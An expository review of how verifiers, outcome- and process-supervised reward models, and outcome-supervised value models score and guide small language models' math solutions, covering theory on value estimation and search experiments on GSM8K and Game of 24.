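# Outcome-Supervised Value Models and the Need for Strong Verifiers in Self-Correction by Small Language Models

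## Background: models that solve problems and models that check them

A language model solves a mathematics problem by writing a solution line by line, ending with an answer. Many of these solutions are wrong, so researchers often pair the model that writes them (the generator) with a verifier, which is anything that judges a solution. The verifier may be a second trained model, the same model with a different prompt, a computer program or the answer key.

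*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) includes a problem that shows what a verifier is for. A kennel has 3 German Shepherds, which each eat 5 kilograms of food a day, and 2 bulldogs, which each eat 3 kilograms. The task is to find how much food the kennel needs for a week. The shepherds eat 15 kilograms a day and the bulldogs 6, so the kennel needs 21 kilograms a day, or 147 a week. A language model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) instead multiplied 5 by 7 and 2 by 7, added the results and answered 49.

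A verifier could help in two ways. The generator could write a hundred attempts, and the verifier could score them and return the best. It would only have to score one attempt that answers 147 above every attempt that gives a different answer. Alternatively, the generator could write a single attempt, and the verifier would decide whether to keep it or send it back for revision. The verifier would then have to judge whether 49 is correct without another attempt to compare it with, so a verifier can be useful for choosing among attempts and still be a bad judge of when to revise. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) calls selection among independent attempts "parallel scaling" and the reworking of earlier output "sequential scaling".

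### Steps, samples and votes

Writing out the steps improves accuracy. When Cobbe and colleagues trained their 6-billion-parameter model to give the answer alone, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that larger models need no special training to write steps, because a few worked examples in the prompt are enough. This technique is now known as chain-of-thought prompting.

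At each point in a solution, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It writes the same solution every time if it always picks the most likely token, but it can write a different one on each run if it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are.

Majority voting is the simplest way to use many samples. Suppose the generator writes N solutions to a question, ending in the answers a₁ to a_N. The vote returns the most frequent answer:

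$$\hat a = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_k = a]$$

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this voting method as self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They reasoned that different correct solutions lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. The kennel problem fits this pattern, since a second, larger model also got it wrong but answered 56 rather than the first model's 49. With 40 samples per problem, voting raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on grade-school word problems. Voting needs no verifier, but it does need answers that a program can match exactly, and it fails when the generator makes one particular mistake more often than it gets the problem right.

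Best-of-N selection replaces the count with a score. A verifier f reads the question q and each complete solution S_k, and the system returns the solution with the highest score:

$$\hat S = \arg\max_{S_k} f(S_k; q)$$

Choosing the solution that a verifier scores highest can recover a correct solution that appears only once in a hundred samples, which a vote would miss. Verifier scores and voting can also be combined. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, added up the verifier's scores for each distinct answer and chose the answer with the largest total. This lowered the error rate by about one percentage point compared with taking the single top-scored solution.

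### The first verifiers trained on final answers

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI needed a test that was easy for people and hard for the models of 2021. They commissioned GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, of which the kennel problem is typical. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and the set is split into 7,500 problems for training and 1,000 for testing.

Their recipe had three stages. They first trained a generator on the worked solutions, but only for two passes through the data, because longer training made its samples too alike. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, about 750,000 in all, and labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer alone. Finally they trained a separate model to predict the label from the question and the solution. At test time the generator wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked one. (Shen and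 colleagues published a similar method in the same year, with a single model that both wrote and ranked.)

On the full training set, the 6-billion-parameter generator with its verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one. OpenAI reported in its announcement that the best system scored 55% on problems where a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. However, the verifier did not help when there was little training data. Cobbe and colleagues attributed this to the verifier memorising correct answers before it learned anything general about good reasoning.

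Three of their side experiments matter for what came later. First, they compared a verifier that scored only the finished solution with one that gave a score after every token. The token-by-token version learned more slowly but ended up better, and they called it a "value function", a term from reinforcement learning. Second, they varied the sizes of the two models separately. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, so they suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse cues rather than thorough checking. Third, they varied the number of solutions sampled per problem. Accuracy rose until about 400 solutions and then declined, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

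### Outcome and process supervision

Outcome supervision trains a scoring model on one label per solution, based on whether the final answer is right, while process supervision uses a label for every step. Uesato and colleagues called the resulting models the outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) and the process-supervised reward model (PRM), and most later work has kept the abbreviations.

Outcome labels cost almost nothing once an answer key exists, but step labels require people to read the solutions. Uesato and colleagues paid people to mark the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. On GSM8K, final-answer error with the same generator was only slightly lower under the process-supervised model (14.1%) than under the outcome-supervised one (14.8%). They started the process-supervised model from the parameters of the outcome-supervised one, so the comparison does not isolate the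 effect of the step labels.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison with far more labels (800,000) and harder problems. The problems came from MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 competition problems in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, whose answers a program can check. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) had introduced it in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, where the language models they tested solved 3% to 7% of the problems. In best-of-N selection, the process-supervised model chose correct solutions for 78.2% of 500 test problems, well ahead of the outcome-supervised model, which only slightly beat majority voting. Because the two models had learned from different solutions, Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with identical training data and a large scoring model in place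 of the human labellers, and process supervision again did better.

The trade-off is still roughly the same. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes outcome rewards as easy to collect but sparse, because they do not show which step caused a failure, and process rewards as denser but harder to collect and easier to exploit when badly specified. Much recent work tries to score steps without human readers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes two such methods. Math-Shepherd estimates step labels by sampling, and PRIME derives a step-level reward from outcome labels alone.

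### Reward and value

All the results above concern finished solutions. A half-finished solution raises a further question, because there are two different things a score could measure. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, borrow two terms from reinforcement learning to keep them apart. Write S^(1:t) for the first t steps of a solution to question q. Then

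$$\text{reward} = p(\text{steps } 1 \ldots t \text{ are correct} \mid S^{(1:t)}, q)$$

$$\text{value} = p(\text{the final answer will be correct} \mid S^{(1:t)}, q)$$

The reward scores the steps already written, while the value estimates how well the solution will turn out once the generator finishes it. The value therefore depends on the generator, and the same partial solution may have a much higher value with a strong generator than with a weak one.

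Game of 24 shows the difference. The player must make 24 from four numbers, using each exactly once, by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, a solver might begin with 4 + 9 = 13. The arithmetic is right, so the reward is high. But this leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24, so the value is zero. Beginning with 13 − 9 = 4 is equally correct, but it leaves 4, 4 and 10, which can make 24, since 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which turned the game into a benchmark, found that around 60% of GPT-4's step-by-step attempts had already failed after the first step.

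The value can also be higher than the reward. A solution with an error in its second line has a low reward, but its value stays above zero if the generator sometimes corrects the error or happens to reach the right answer anyway.

In practice, the distinction is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Uesato and colleagues told their labellers to mark a step as a major mistake if it was false, or if nobody could reach the right answer without undoing it. A true step such as 4 + 9 = 13 can therefore count as a mistake, so their process labels partly reflect whether the solution can still succeed. Automatic labels reflect this more strongly. As V and colleagues describe it, many methods count a step as correct if a language model can reach a right answer from there within a fixed number of tries, so the label estimates value even though it is called a process reward. The type of label also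 doesn't determine what a model learns. On GSM8K, Uesato and colleagues found that the predictions of their outcome-trained models agreed more closely with the step labels than with the outcome labels used in training, though they cautioned that this might be specific to the dataset.

Scoring partial solutions makes guided decoding possible. The generator proposes several next steps, the scoring model rates each extended solution, and the search continues only from the best. Yu and colleagues argue that value is the right score for guided decoding, and they offer a proof that outcome supervision yields it. They call an outcome-supervised model used this way an outcome-supervised value model (OVM).

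### Self-correction

In self-correction, a system revises a solution it has already written. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024), in *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, split this process into two parts. A verifier first judges the solution. The solution stands if the verifier accepts it; otherwise, a refiner writes a critique and a new version. The refiner may be the model that generated the solution or a copy of it with extra training. Zhang and colleagues call a language model small if it has at most about 13 billion parameters.

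Voting and best-of-N selection are not self-correction, because neither rewrites an answer. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treat them as baselines that any self-correction method should beat.

The most important detail in interpreting a self-correction result is the source of the verdict on whether the answer was right. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) coined "intrinsic self-correction" for the case in which a model revises its answer with no outside signal about whether the answer was wrong. In externally guided self-correction, the signal comes from a source such as a code interpreter, a search engine, a person or a stronger model. An oracle verifier checks answers against the answer key, so it never sends a right answer back for revision. Huang and colleagues point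 out that anyone who already has the key has little reason to ask the model, and Kamoi and colleagues class such set-ups as unrealistic. The one legitimate use of an oracle is to measure how much a given refiner could achieve with perfect verdicts.

Researchers define "intrinsic" self-correction differently when training is involved. Zhang and colleagues count a small model as its own verifier even after they have trained a copy of it on final-answer labels. Kamoi and colleagues classify fine-tuning as external information, along with tools and search. The difference matters because a model trained on these labels has learned from an answer key, even if it cannot consult one at test time.

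### Missed errors and false alarms

A verifier that accepts or rejects can go wrong in two ways.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Solution is right** | Correct acceptance (true positive rate, TPR) | False alarm (1 − TPR) |
| **Solution is wrong** | Missed error (1 − TNR) | Correct rejection (true negative rate, TNR) |

A missed error leaves a wrong answer in place. A false alarm sends a right answer to the refiner, which may spoil it. Let p be the share of first attempts that are right, c the chance that the refiner repairs a wrong solution it receives, and d the chance that it spoils a right one. One round of revision then changes accuracy by

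$$\Delta = (1-p)\cdot \text{TNR}\cdot c \;-\; p\cdot(1-\text{TPR})\cdot d$$

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 problems right. Its verifier catches half of the 30 wrong answers but also wrongly flags a fifth of the right ones. The refiner repairs one in five of the wrong solutions it receives and spoils half of the right ones. Revision therefore gains 3 problems and loses 7. With an oracle verifier, the same refiner would gain 6 and lose none. False alarms do more harm when the first attempts are better, because there are more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair.

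Best-of-N selection tolerates more verifier error than revision does. If a verifier scores every solution to a problem 0.2 too high, it still picks the same one. Revision uses a fixed threshold to accept or reject a solution, so the same shift can cause it to accept incorrect ones.

Papers don't use consistent terms for these mistakes, and "false positive" causes the most confusion. Cobbe and colleagues, and later Lightman and colleagues, use it for a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning, which makes it a flaw in the training labels. Zhang and colleagues use it for a wrong solution that the verifier accepts, which is a missed error in the table above. Someone who thinks of the verifier as an error detector could reasonably use it for a false alarm. "False negative" is also confusing, because Cobbe and colleagues apply it to a solution with a right answer and faulty reasoning,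 then add that the verifier was correct to give it a low score. In the table, and in most of the experiments, "right" means only that the final answer matches the key.

This early work raises two questions. The first is why a model trained on final-answer labels can guide a search through individual steps, when those labels carry no information about any single step. In early experiments by Uesato and colleagues, choosing among candidates after each step raised the final-answer error by 1–2% compared with choosing among whole solutions, yet Yu and colleagues used a model trained on such labels to guide a search. The second question is why a small model's judgment of its own answers is such a poor guide to what it should revise. Zhang and colleagues gave a small model the same kind of training so that it could judge its own answers, and found that its judgments limited revision more than its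 ability to rewrite did.

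## Theory: why training on final answers yields a value estimate

Final-answer labels on many solutions give information about individual steps that the label on a single solution can't. If most of the solutions that open with a certain step end in the right answer, that step is a good place to continue from. The value of a partial solution is its success rate, the fraction of its completions that reach the right answer. Yu and colleagues proved that, in an ideal case, a model trained on final-answer labels learns these values.

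### The derivation

For each training question the generator writes n solutions. Solution S_i gets the label y_i = 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The next move is to copy this label to every prefix of the solution, where a prefix is the first t steps. A five-step solution with a right answer thus supplies five training examples, all labelled 1, even if its second step was a blunder. (In practice Yu and colleagues copy the label to every token, which leaves the argument unchanged.)

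The model f gives each prefix a score, and training minimises the squared gap between score and label. The loss averages these squared gaps over the question set 𝒬 and the n solutions to each question, adding up every prefix length t:

$$L = \frac{1}{n\,|\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{q,\,i,\,t}\bigl[\,y_i - f(S_i^{(1:t)};q)\,\bigr]^2$$

Now take one prefix x of one question and call its score v_x. Suppose the model can set v_x freely, without disturbing the score of any other prefix. Only the solutions that begin with x contribute terms containing v_x, so the derivative is

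$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_x} = \frac{2}{|\mathcal{Q}|\,n}\sum_{i:\,S_i \text{ begins with } x}(v_x - y_i)$$

Setting it to zero gives

$$v_x = \frac{\text{number of solutions that begin with } x \text{ and end right}}{\text{number of solutions that begin with } x}$$

As the number of samples grows, this share approaches the probability that the generator, continuing from x, reaches a right answer.

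Suppose 10 sampled solutions begin with x and 7 of them end right. The part of the loss that depends on v_x is proportional to 7(1 − v_x)² + 3v_x². This equals 3 at a score of 1, 2.5 at a score of 0.5, and reaches its minimum of 2.1 at 0.7. Suppose also that the 10 solutions split at the next step, 6 taking branch A and 4 taking branch B:

| Prefix | Samples | Ending right | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
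| x | 10 | 7 | 0.70 |
| x, then A | 6 | 5 | 0.83 |
| x, then B | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |

Nobody has judged either step, yet the scores favour A.

Whether the model learns a probability depends on the loss. Cross-entropy, the other common loss for yes-or-no labels, is also minimized at 0.7. Absolute error is minimized at 1, because most of the labels for x are 1, so a model trained with it would learn the majority label instead of a probability.

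The score of x is also the average of its branches' scores, weighted by how often the generator takes each one (0.6 × 0.83 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.70). A next step drawn from the generator therefore has, on average, the same value as the path it extends, and the best of several such steps has on average at least that value. The same holds at every later step, and the final value is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so guided decoding with exact values succeeds at least as often as the generator does alone. Scores for correctness don't guarantee this, as the opening 4 + 9 = 13 in Game of 24 showed.

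### Why the same model gives a reward at the end

The outcome of a partial solution is open because the generator may finish it in many ways. Once a solution is finished, every sample that matches it in full has the same answer and hence the same label, so its optimal score is 0 or 1. Yu and colleagues accordingly describe the score as a value until the answer is visible and as a reward after that. This reward concerns only the answer, not the reasoning behind it.

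A score of 0.7 also means different things for finished and partial solutions. A finished solution to a new problem is already either correct or incorrect, so the score reflects the model's uncertainty about which it is. For a partial solution, 0.7 would be exactly right if the generator went on to reach the correct answer seven times in ten.

In reinforcement learning, the value after step t of an m-step solution is the expected sum of all later rewards R, each shrunk by a discount factor γ for every step of delay:

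$$V_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{m-t}\gamma^{\,j-1}R_{t+j}\right]$$

Yu and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 1, make every intermediate reward 0, and make the last reward 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The sum of the rewards is then 1 or 0, so its expectation is the probability of a right answer.

With a different discount factor or reward, the value would no longer match the probability of success. With γ = 0.9, a path certain to succeed in five more steps would have a value of 0.66, while a path with one step left and a 70% chance of success would have a value of 0.70, so the search would choose the riskier path. If every true step earned a point, a step such as 4 + 9 = 13 would add to the value of a path that cannot succeed.

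### What the proof leaves open

The share in the derivation is an average over solutions that one generator wrote, with one prompt and at one temperature. A stronger generator would raise the true values, but the trained scores would not change. Guided decoding causes a mild version of this mismatch, because the scores estimate the chance of a correct answer if the generator finishes alone, while during a search the value model helps select the remaining steps.

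Evidence that outcome-supervised value models transfer between generators mostly concerns finished solutions. *AutoPSV* (Lu, Dou et al., 2024) trained an outcome-supervised verifier on solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and used it to pick one of five answers from Qwen-72B-Chat, a model ten times larger. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.0% for a single answer to 85.0%, compared with 81.3% for majority voting. However, the value of an unfinished solution depends on the model writing it, while the correctness of a finished answer does not, so this result is only weak evidence about whether values transfer.

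A second, more serious gap is that most prefixes in the training data occur exactly once, since two samples may share a first line but rarely share their first four lines word for word. For such a prefix, the best score is the label of its only sample, 0 or 1. A network flexible enough to reach the minimum of the training loss would therefore memorise the labels, as Cobbe and colleagues suspected their verifiers of doing when data was short. The derivation assumes that the network can set each score freely. The method works only because a real network can't, and instead gives similar scores to similar prefixes, which pools their labels.

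The theory covers only the case of unlimited data, where the conditional probability of success has the lowest expected squared error among all functions. Experiments have to show how close a trained network comes to it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that outcome supervision may need a considerably larger dataset than process supervision, and they did not test how well their value model generalises.

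Even where prefixes do repeat, small counts give rough estimates. A share v computed from N samples has a standard error of √(v(1 − v)/N). In the worked example, branch A leads branch B by 0.33, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.29, so the ranking could easily be wrong. *The Critical Horizon* (2026), a theoretical study of supervision in multi-stage processes, makes the general point that a learner with outcome labels can judge a step only by how it changes the distribution of outcomes. The labels therefore can't reveal a mistake that the generator always repairs. If a mistake lowers the success rate from 60% to 50%, it takes about 200 samples through each version of the step for the difference to reach two standard errors.

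Search then makes the errors worse, because it picks the step with the highest score, which is likely to be an overestimate. Suppose 20 candidate steps all have a true value of 0.5, and each is scored by the share of 10 samples that reach a correct answer. The highest of the 20 scores will average about 0.79, but the chosen step's true value is still 0.5. The proof does not bound this effect, though later experiments have measured it.

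### Estimating value by sampling continuations

A more direct way to learn the value of a prefix is to have the generator finish it many times and count how often it reaches the correct answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, call this model-induced process supervision (MiPS). They sample solutions to each training problem, treat every line as a step, and have the same generator complete each prefix several times. They then label each prefix with the share of its completions that are correct and train a verifier to predict that label.

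MiPS thus replaces one noisy label per prefix with an average over several, but it requires extra samples, which outcome supervision does not. Solutions in the MATH data averaged 11 lines, so ten completions from each of the ten unfinished prefixes would add 100 samples for every original solution.

Wang and colleagues warn that an imperfect generator makes MiPS underestimate the accuracy of steps. A sound step gets a low label if the generator tends to make mistakes after it. This is an error if the label is meant to measure the step's correctness, but not if it is meant to estimate the step's value.

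The distinction matters when ranking finished solutions, because a verifier that scores every step must combine its scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues, who used human labels, took the product of the scores or the lowest one, so a single bad step gave the whole solution a low score. With MiPS labels, both rules did worse than an ordinary outcome-trained verifier, while taking the highest score did better. Reading the scores as value estimates suggests why, since a low score early in a solution may only mean that the problem is hard for this generator, which is no reason to reject a solution that later got past the difficulty. Wang and colleagues also found that the labels of early steps were noisier and that including the scores of those steps could hurt selection.

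Math-Shepherd, developed at the same time, uses a cruder "hard" label: 1 if any completion reaches the correct answer, and 0 otherwise. A prefix that succeeds in 1 completion of 10 therefore gets the same label as one that succeeds in 9. This label is closer to a measure of whether the steps so far are sound, and the lowest-score rule suits it better. In tests with three 7-billion-parameter models on GSM8K, soft labels (the share of completions that reach the correct answer) with the highest-score rule were the most accurate every time, followed by hard labels with the lowest-score rule. For the strongest model, the accuracies were 80.3% and 79.2%.

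With Google's PaLM 2 models, selecting solutions with a MiPS-trained verifier gave higher accuracy than selecting with an outcome-trained one, by 0.67 percentage points on GSM8K, 4.16 on MATH and 0.92 on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The outcome-trained verifier learned to score only the last token of a solution, so it was not a value model in Yu and colleagues' sense, and the gains do not show that repeated sampling beats copying the label to every prefix. With several of the verifiers, accuracy also tended to fall as the number of candidates grew, as would be expected when selecting on noisy scores.

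### Step labels from changes in the score

Lu and colleagues avoid the extra sampling. Their method, AutoPSV, starts from the result of Yu and colleagues, which they restate as a theorem: an outcome-supervised model's score for a prefix estimates its chance of success. If that holds, a bad step should show up as a sudden drop. They therefore compute the relative change in score from one prefix to the next,

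$$\Delta^t = \frac{f(S^{(1:t+1)};q) - f(S^{(1:t)};q)}{f(S^{(1:t)};q)}$$

and compare it with a threshold, typically −0.5. A fall from 0.7 to 0.5 is a change of −0.29, which passes. A fall from 0.7 to 0.3 is a change of −0.57, which marks an error, and every later step in the solution then also counts as wrong. A second verifier trains on these labels. Once the first model exists, the procedure needs neither an answer key nor further samples, so it can label solutions to problems whose answers nobody has recorded.

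Lu and colleagues tested the idea on calculation errors, meaning lines where the two sides of an equals sign are not equal. The drops identified these errors with a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.90 at a threshold of −0.5, and with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.80 at −0.9. These results are encouraging, but a simple program can find such errors too. A correct step that doesn't help reach the answer is harder to handle. Its score should also drop sharply, and AutoPSV would then label it wrong, so these "process" labels again mix whether a step is correct with whether it is likely to lead to the right answer. Every mistake by the model that produced the labels also carries over into them.

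Work on training generators gives a theoretical reason to look at changes in value. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studied learners that treat value estimates as rewards for individual steps. It proved that a step's advantage, the value after the step minus the value before, is a sound reward because a generator that maximises total advantage also maximises its chance of success. Using the values themselves as rewards can produce a worse generator.

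Suppose two solutions start from a value of 0.5. The first then scores 0.8, 0.8 and finally 0 because it fails, while the second scores 0.2, 0.3 and finally 1 because it succeeds. Adding up the values ranks the failed solution higher, 1.6 to 1.5. Adding up the changes in value gives −0.5 for the failed solution and +0.5 for the successful one, because the intermediate values cancel. AutoPSV's numerator is an estimate of the advantage, but the theorem no longer applies once AutoPSV divides by the earlier score and applies a threshold.

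### How many labelled solutions are enough

Jia and colleagues gave the most general answer to how many more final-answer labels than step labels a model would need to learn about steps. They consider a fixed set of H-step solutions collected from some generator, and assume that each step earns a hidden reward that depends only on the current state and the step taken. Process supervision reveals each reward, while outcome supervision reveals only their total.

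Their learner searches a set of candidate reward functions ℛ for the one whose totals best fit the observed totals, again by least squares. It can then hand the fitted step rewards to any algorithm that expects process supervision. The worry is how well the fitted function r̂ judges a different generator π, which may favour solutions that are rare in the data. With J(π) for the true average total of π, and J with subscript r̂ for the average that the fitted rewards predict, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

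$$\left|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\right| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}|}}$$

where |𝒟| is the number of labelled solutions and the sign ≲ hides a constant. An error of ε therefore requires on the order of H³C_sa/ε² solutions, leaving the logarithm aside. Process supervision also needs on the order of C_sa/ε² in the worst case, so the extra cost of outcome labels is at most polynomial in the length of the solution.

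The main assumption concerns the coverage coefficient C_sa. This is the largest ratio, across all pairs of a state and a step, of how often π visits the pair to how often the data-collecting generator did. Earlier analyses often used the same ratio for entire solutions, which can be much larger. For example, if the generator chooses at random between two options 20 times in a row and π always takes the first option, then π makes each of its choices twice as often as the generator, so C_sa is 2. The ratio for the full sequence is 2²⁰, or about a million.

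The smaller ratio is enough, which is surprising because errors in the fitted step rewards could cancel in the total. The proof rules this out by using states that many solutions pass through. The steps before and after such a state vary independently, so errors before it cannot reliably offset errors after it. A good fit to the totals therefore forces a good fit both before and after the state.

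Game of 24 has this structure because only the remaining numbers matter, and different moves can leave the same numbers. Ordinary text lacks it because a language model conditions on everything written so far, so each state has exactly one history. Jia and colleagues note that in this token-level setting, state coverage essentially reduces to coverage of entire solutions. The comparison between the two kinds of supervision still holds, but the coefficient in both guarantees may be enormous, in which case the theorem is little help in estimating how much data a real verifier needs.

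Guo's (2026) doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, claims that for solutions of n steps, outcome supervision needs on the order of n/ln n times as many examples as process supervision, or about 6.7 times as many for 20 steps. Its assumptions differ from those of Jia and colleagues. The learner must produce a verifier rather than a generator, and the result does not depend on coverage. It instead requires the class of generators to include two that produce the same distribution of final answers through different intermediate steps. The two results would be compatible even under the same assumptions, because Jia and colleagues allow a polynomial gap and n/ln n grows more slowly than n.

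However, the thesis does not establish the ratio. With T examples, its upper bound on error under process supervision is proportional to n ln(T/n)/T, and its lower bound under outcome supervision is proportional to n ln T/T. These differ only in the logarithm, so their ratio cannot give a factor of n/ln n. The longer proof in the appendix is for a different ratio, T/ln T, and its intermediate estimates imply that process supervision needs more examples than outcome supervision. Guo also reports an experiment on MATH in which outcome supervision needed 4.8 times as many examples as process supervision. That measurement does not depend on the proof, but a single ratio at an average length of about 14 steps cannot show how the gap grows with length.

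*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) establishes a firmer separation between outcome and process supervision. It proves that when the outcome is a noisy total of step rewards, on the order of H⁴/ε² labelled solutions are sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. Ren and Xie compare this with an earlier lower bound of H³/ε² for process supervision and conclude that outcome supervision requires a factor of H more solutions. (Their totals run from 0 to H, while those of Jia and colleagues run from 0 to 1, so the exponents in the two papers are not directly comparable.) Their hard case is a fixed chain with two options at each step and good coverage, so the extra factor can only come from having to infer H separate choices from a single noisy number.

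In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied learners that gather their own data. They found that outcome and process supervision are nearly equal under a coverage condition, but they also built two-step problems where outcome labels require exponentially more data as the number of features in the reward grows.

The most telling exception for mathematics arises when the outcome is a product rather than a sum, as it is when a solution succeeds only if every step is right. Ren and Xie proved that learning from outcomes may then take on the order of 2^H solutions, even with good coverage. For example, random attempts open a combination lock with 20 two-way switches about once in a million tries, and every failure looks the same. If someone instead marked each switch as right or wrong, one attempt would reveal the whole combination.

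A generator that already solves a fair share of its training problems produces samples with both kinds of label. But if it never solves a particular problem, every label for that problem is 0, so the best score for every prefix is also 0. The value model can't learn from that problem to distinguish promising steps from hopeless ones.

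## Search experiments: the outcome-supervised value model on GSM8K and Game of 24

Yu and colleagues used GSM8K and Game of 24 to test whether a trained value model's scores are good enough to guide a search. A correct step in a GSM8K word problem nearly always brings the answer closer, but in Game of 24 a first move can be arithmetically correct and still make it impossible to reach 24.

### Building the value model

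Yu and colleagues used two open 7-billion-parameter models, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, as generators. They fine-tuned both on the worked solutions in GSM8K's training set, with a line break marking the end of each step. For Game of 24 they fine-tuned only Llama2-7B, using games 1 to 900 from a list ordered from easy to hard by how long people take to solve them. They left out games 901 to 1,000, on which Yao and colleagues had tested GPT-4.

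Each generator then wrote 100 solutions to every training question, and a program labelled each one correct or incorrect. For GSM8K, it compared the final number with the answer key. For Game of 24, it checked that the final equation equalled 24 and used each of the four numbers once. This produced 747,300 labelled solutions for GSM8K and 90,000 for Game of 24.

The value model began as a copy of the generator. Yu and colleagues added a scoring head, a small linear layer that outputs one number after each token, and trained the model to bring that number close to the solution's label. They kept next-token prediction as a second training objective, as Cobbe and colleagues had done. They trained the model for one pass through the GSM8K data and ten passes through the smaller Game of 24 set.

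The same value model can rank complete solutions and guide a search. Best-of-N and guided search can therefore be compared using the same generator and value model, so that they differ only in when they use the scores.

### A search with 20 candidates

The search has two settings. K is the number of candidates at each step, and the beam size b is the number that survive. With K = 20 and b = 4 it runs as follows:

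1. The generator writes 20 possible first steps.
2. The value model scores all 20, and the search keeps the best 4.
3. The generator writes 5 different second steps for each of the 4, which makes 20 two-step solutions.
4. The value model scores these 20, and the search again keeps the best 4, even if they all share the same first step.
5. The cycle repeats until the solutions are complete or reach ten steps. The system then returns the one with the highest score.

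Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the 20 first steps might include 4 + 9 = 13 many times and 13 − 9 = 4 only twice. If the value model scores the first near 0 and the second much higher, the search drops 4 + 9 = 13, which cannot lead to 24, before the generator continues from it. The generator often repeated itself on Game of 24, so the search prioritized non-duplicate candidates there.

If the beam size equals K, every candidate gets one continuation and the search drops nothing until the end, which is best-of-N selection. If the beam size is 1, all K continuations start from the best step so far. The generator writes K steps per round in either case, so the amount of text is about the same as for K complete solutions. Guidance also requires memory for the value model and compute to run it after every step.

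### What the search gained

The results below date from 2023. Percentages for sampling methods are averages over three runs, and the guided-search rows show results for the best beam size.

| Method | GSM8K, Llama2-7B | GSM8K, Mistral-7B | Game of 24, Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, most likely token each time | 38.6% | 58.4% | 11% |
| Majority vote of 100 | 57.4% | 72.6% | 11.7% |
| Best of 20 | 65.5% | 81.8% | 65.3% |
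| Guided search, K = 20 | 69.0% | 82.6% | 78.7% |
| Best of 100 | 71.9% | 84.7% | 95.3% |
| Guided search, K = 100 | 73.8% | 84.7% | 98.3% |

Most of the improvement over voting came from having a trained scorer. With Llama2-7B on GSM8K, using the scorer to pick the best of 100 candidates instead of voting among them added 14.5 points, and using it to guide the search added another 1.9. Guidance helped more when there were few candidates and when an early mistake ruined the solution. It added 13.4 points in Game of 24 with 20 candidates, but nothing with Mistral-7B and 100 candidates.

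The smaller gains are uncertain. The three runs show how much the results vary with the random draws, but not with the choice of test problems or the particular training run. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so an accuracy near 72% has a standard error of about 1.2 points. With only 100 games in Game of 24, an accuracy near 79% has a standard error of about 4 points. Comparisons between methods are more precise than these figures suggest because all the methods were tested on the same problems, but the 1.9-point gain is still modest evidence, and the 13-point gain is much stronger.

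Yu and colleagues counted how many candidates in the final round had the right answer before the system chose one, which gives more direct evidence that the scores steer the generator. For Llama2-7B on GSM8K, the share was about 33% without guidance and 65.7% with 20 candidates and a beam of 4. In Game of 24, it rose from 8.8% to 46.7% with the same settings, and to 76.7% with a beam of 1.

Guidance can improve the pool of candidates without improving the final choice. For Mistral-7B with 100 candidates, it raised the share of right answers from 52% to about 82%, but final accuracy stayed at 84.7%. Since about half of the unguided samples were already right, most problems probably had a right candidate even without guidance, and the remaining failures came from problems the generator couldn't solve or solutions the model scored wrongly.

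These were strong results for small models at the time. Yao and colleagues had reached 74% on Game of 24 by having GPT-4 rate each partial solution as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" and keeping the best five. Their search also relied on value estimates, but these came from prompting and needed no training. The comparison is uneven because GPT-4 had seen only a few worked examples, while Llama2-7B had trained on 900 games.

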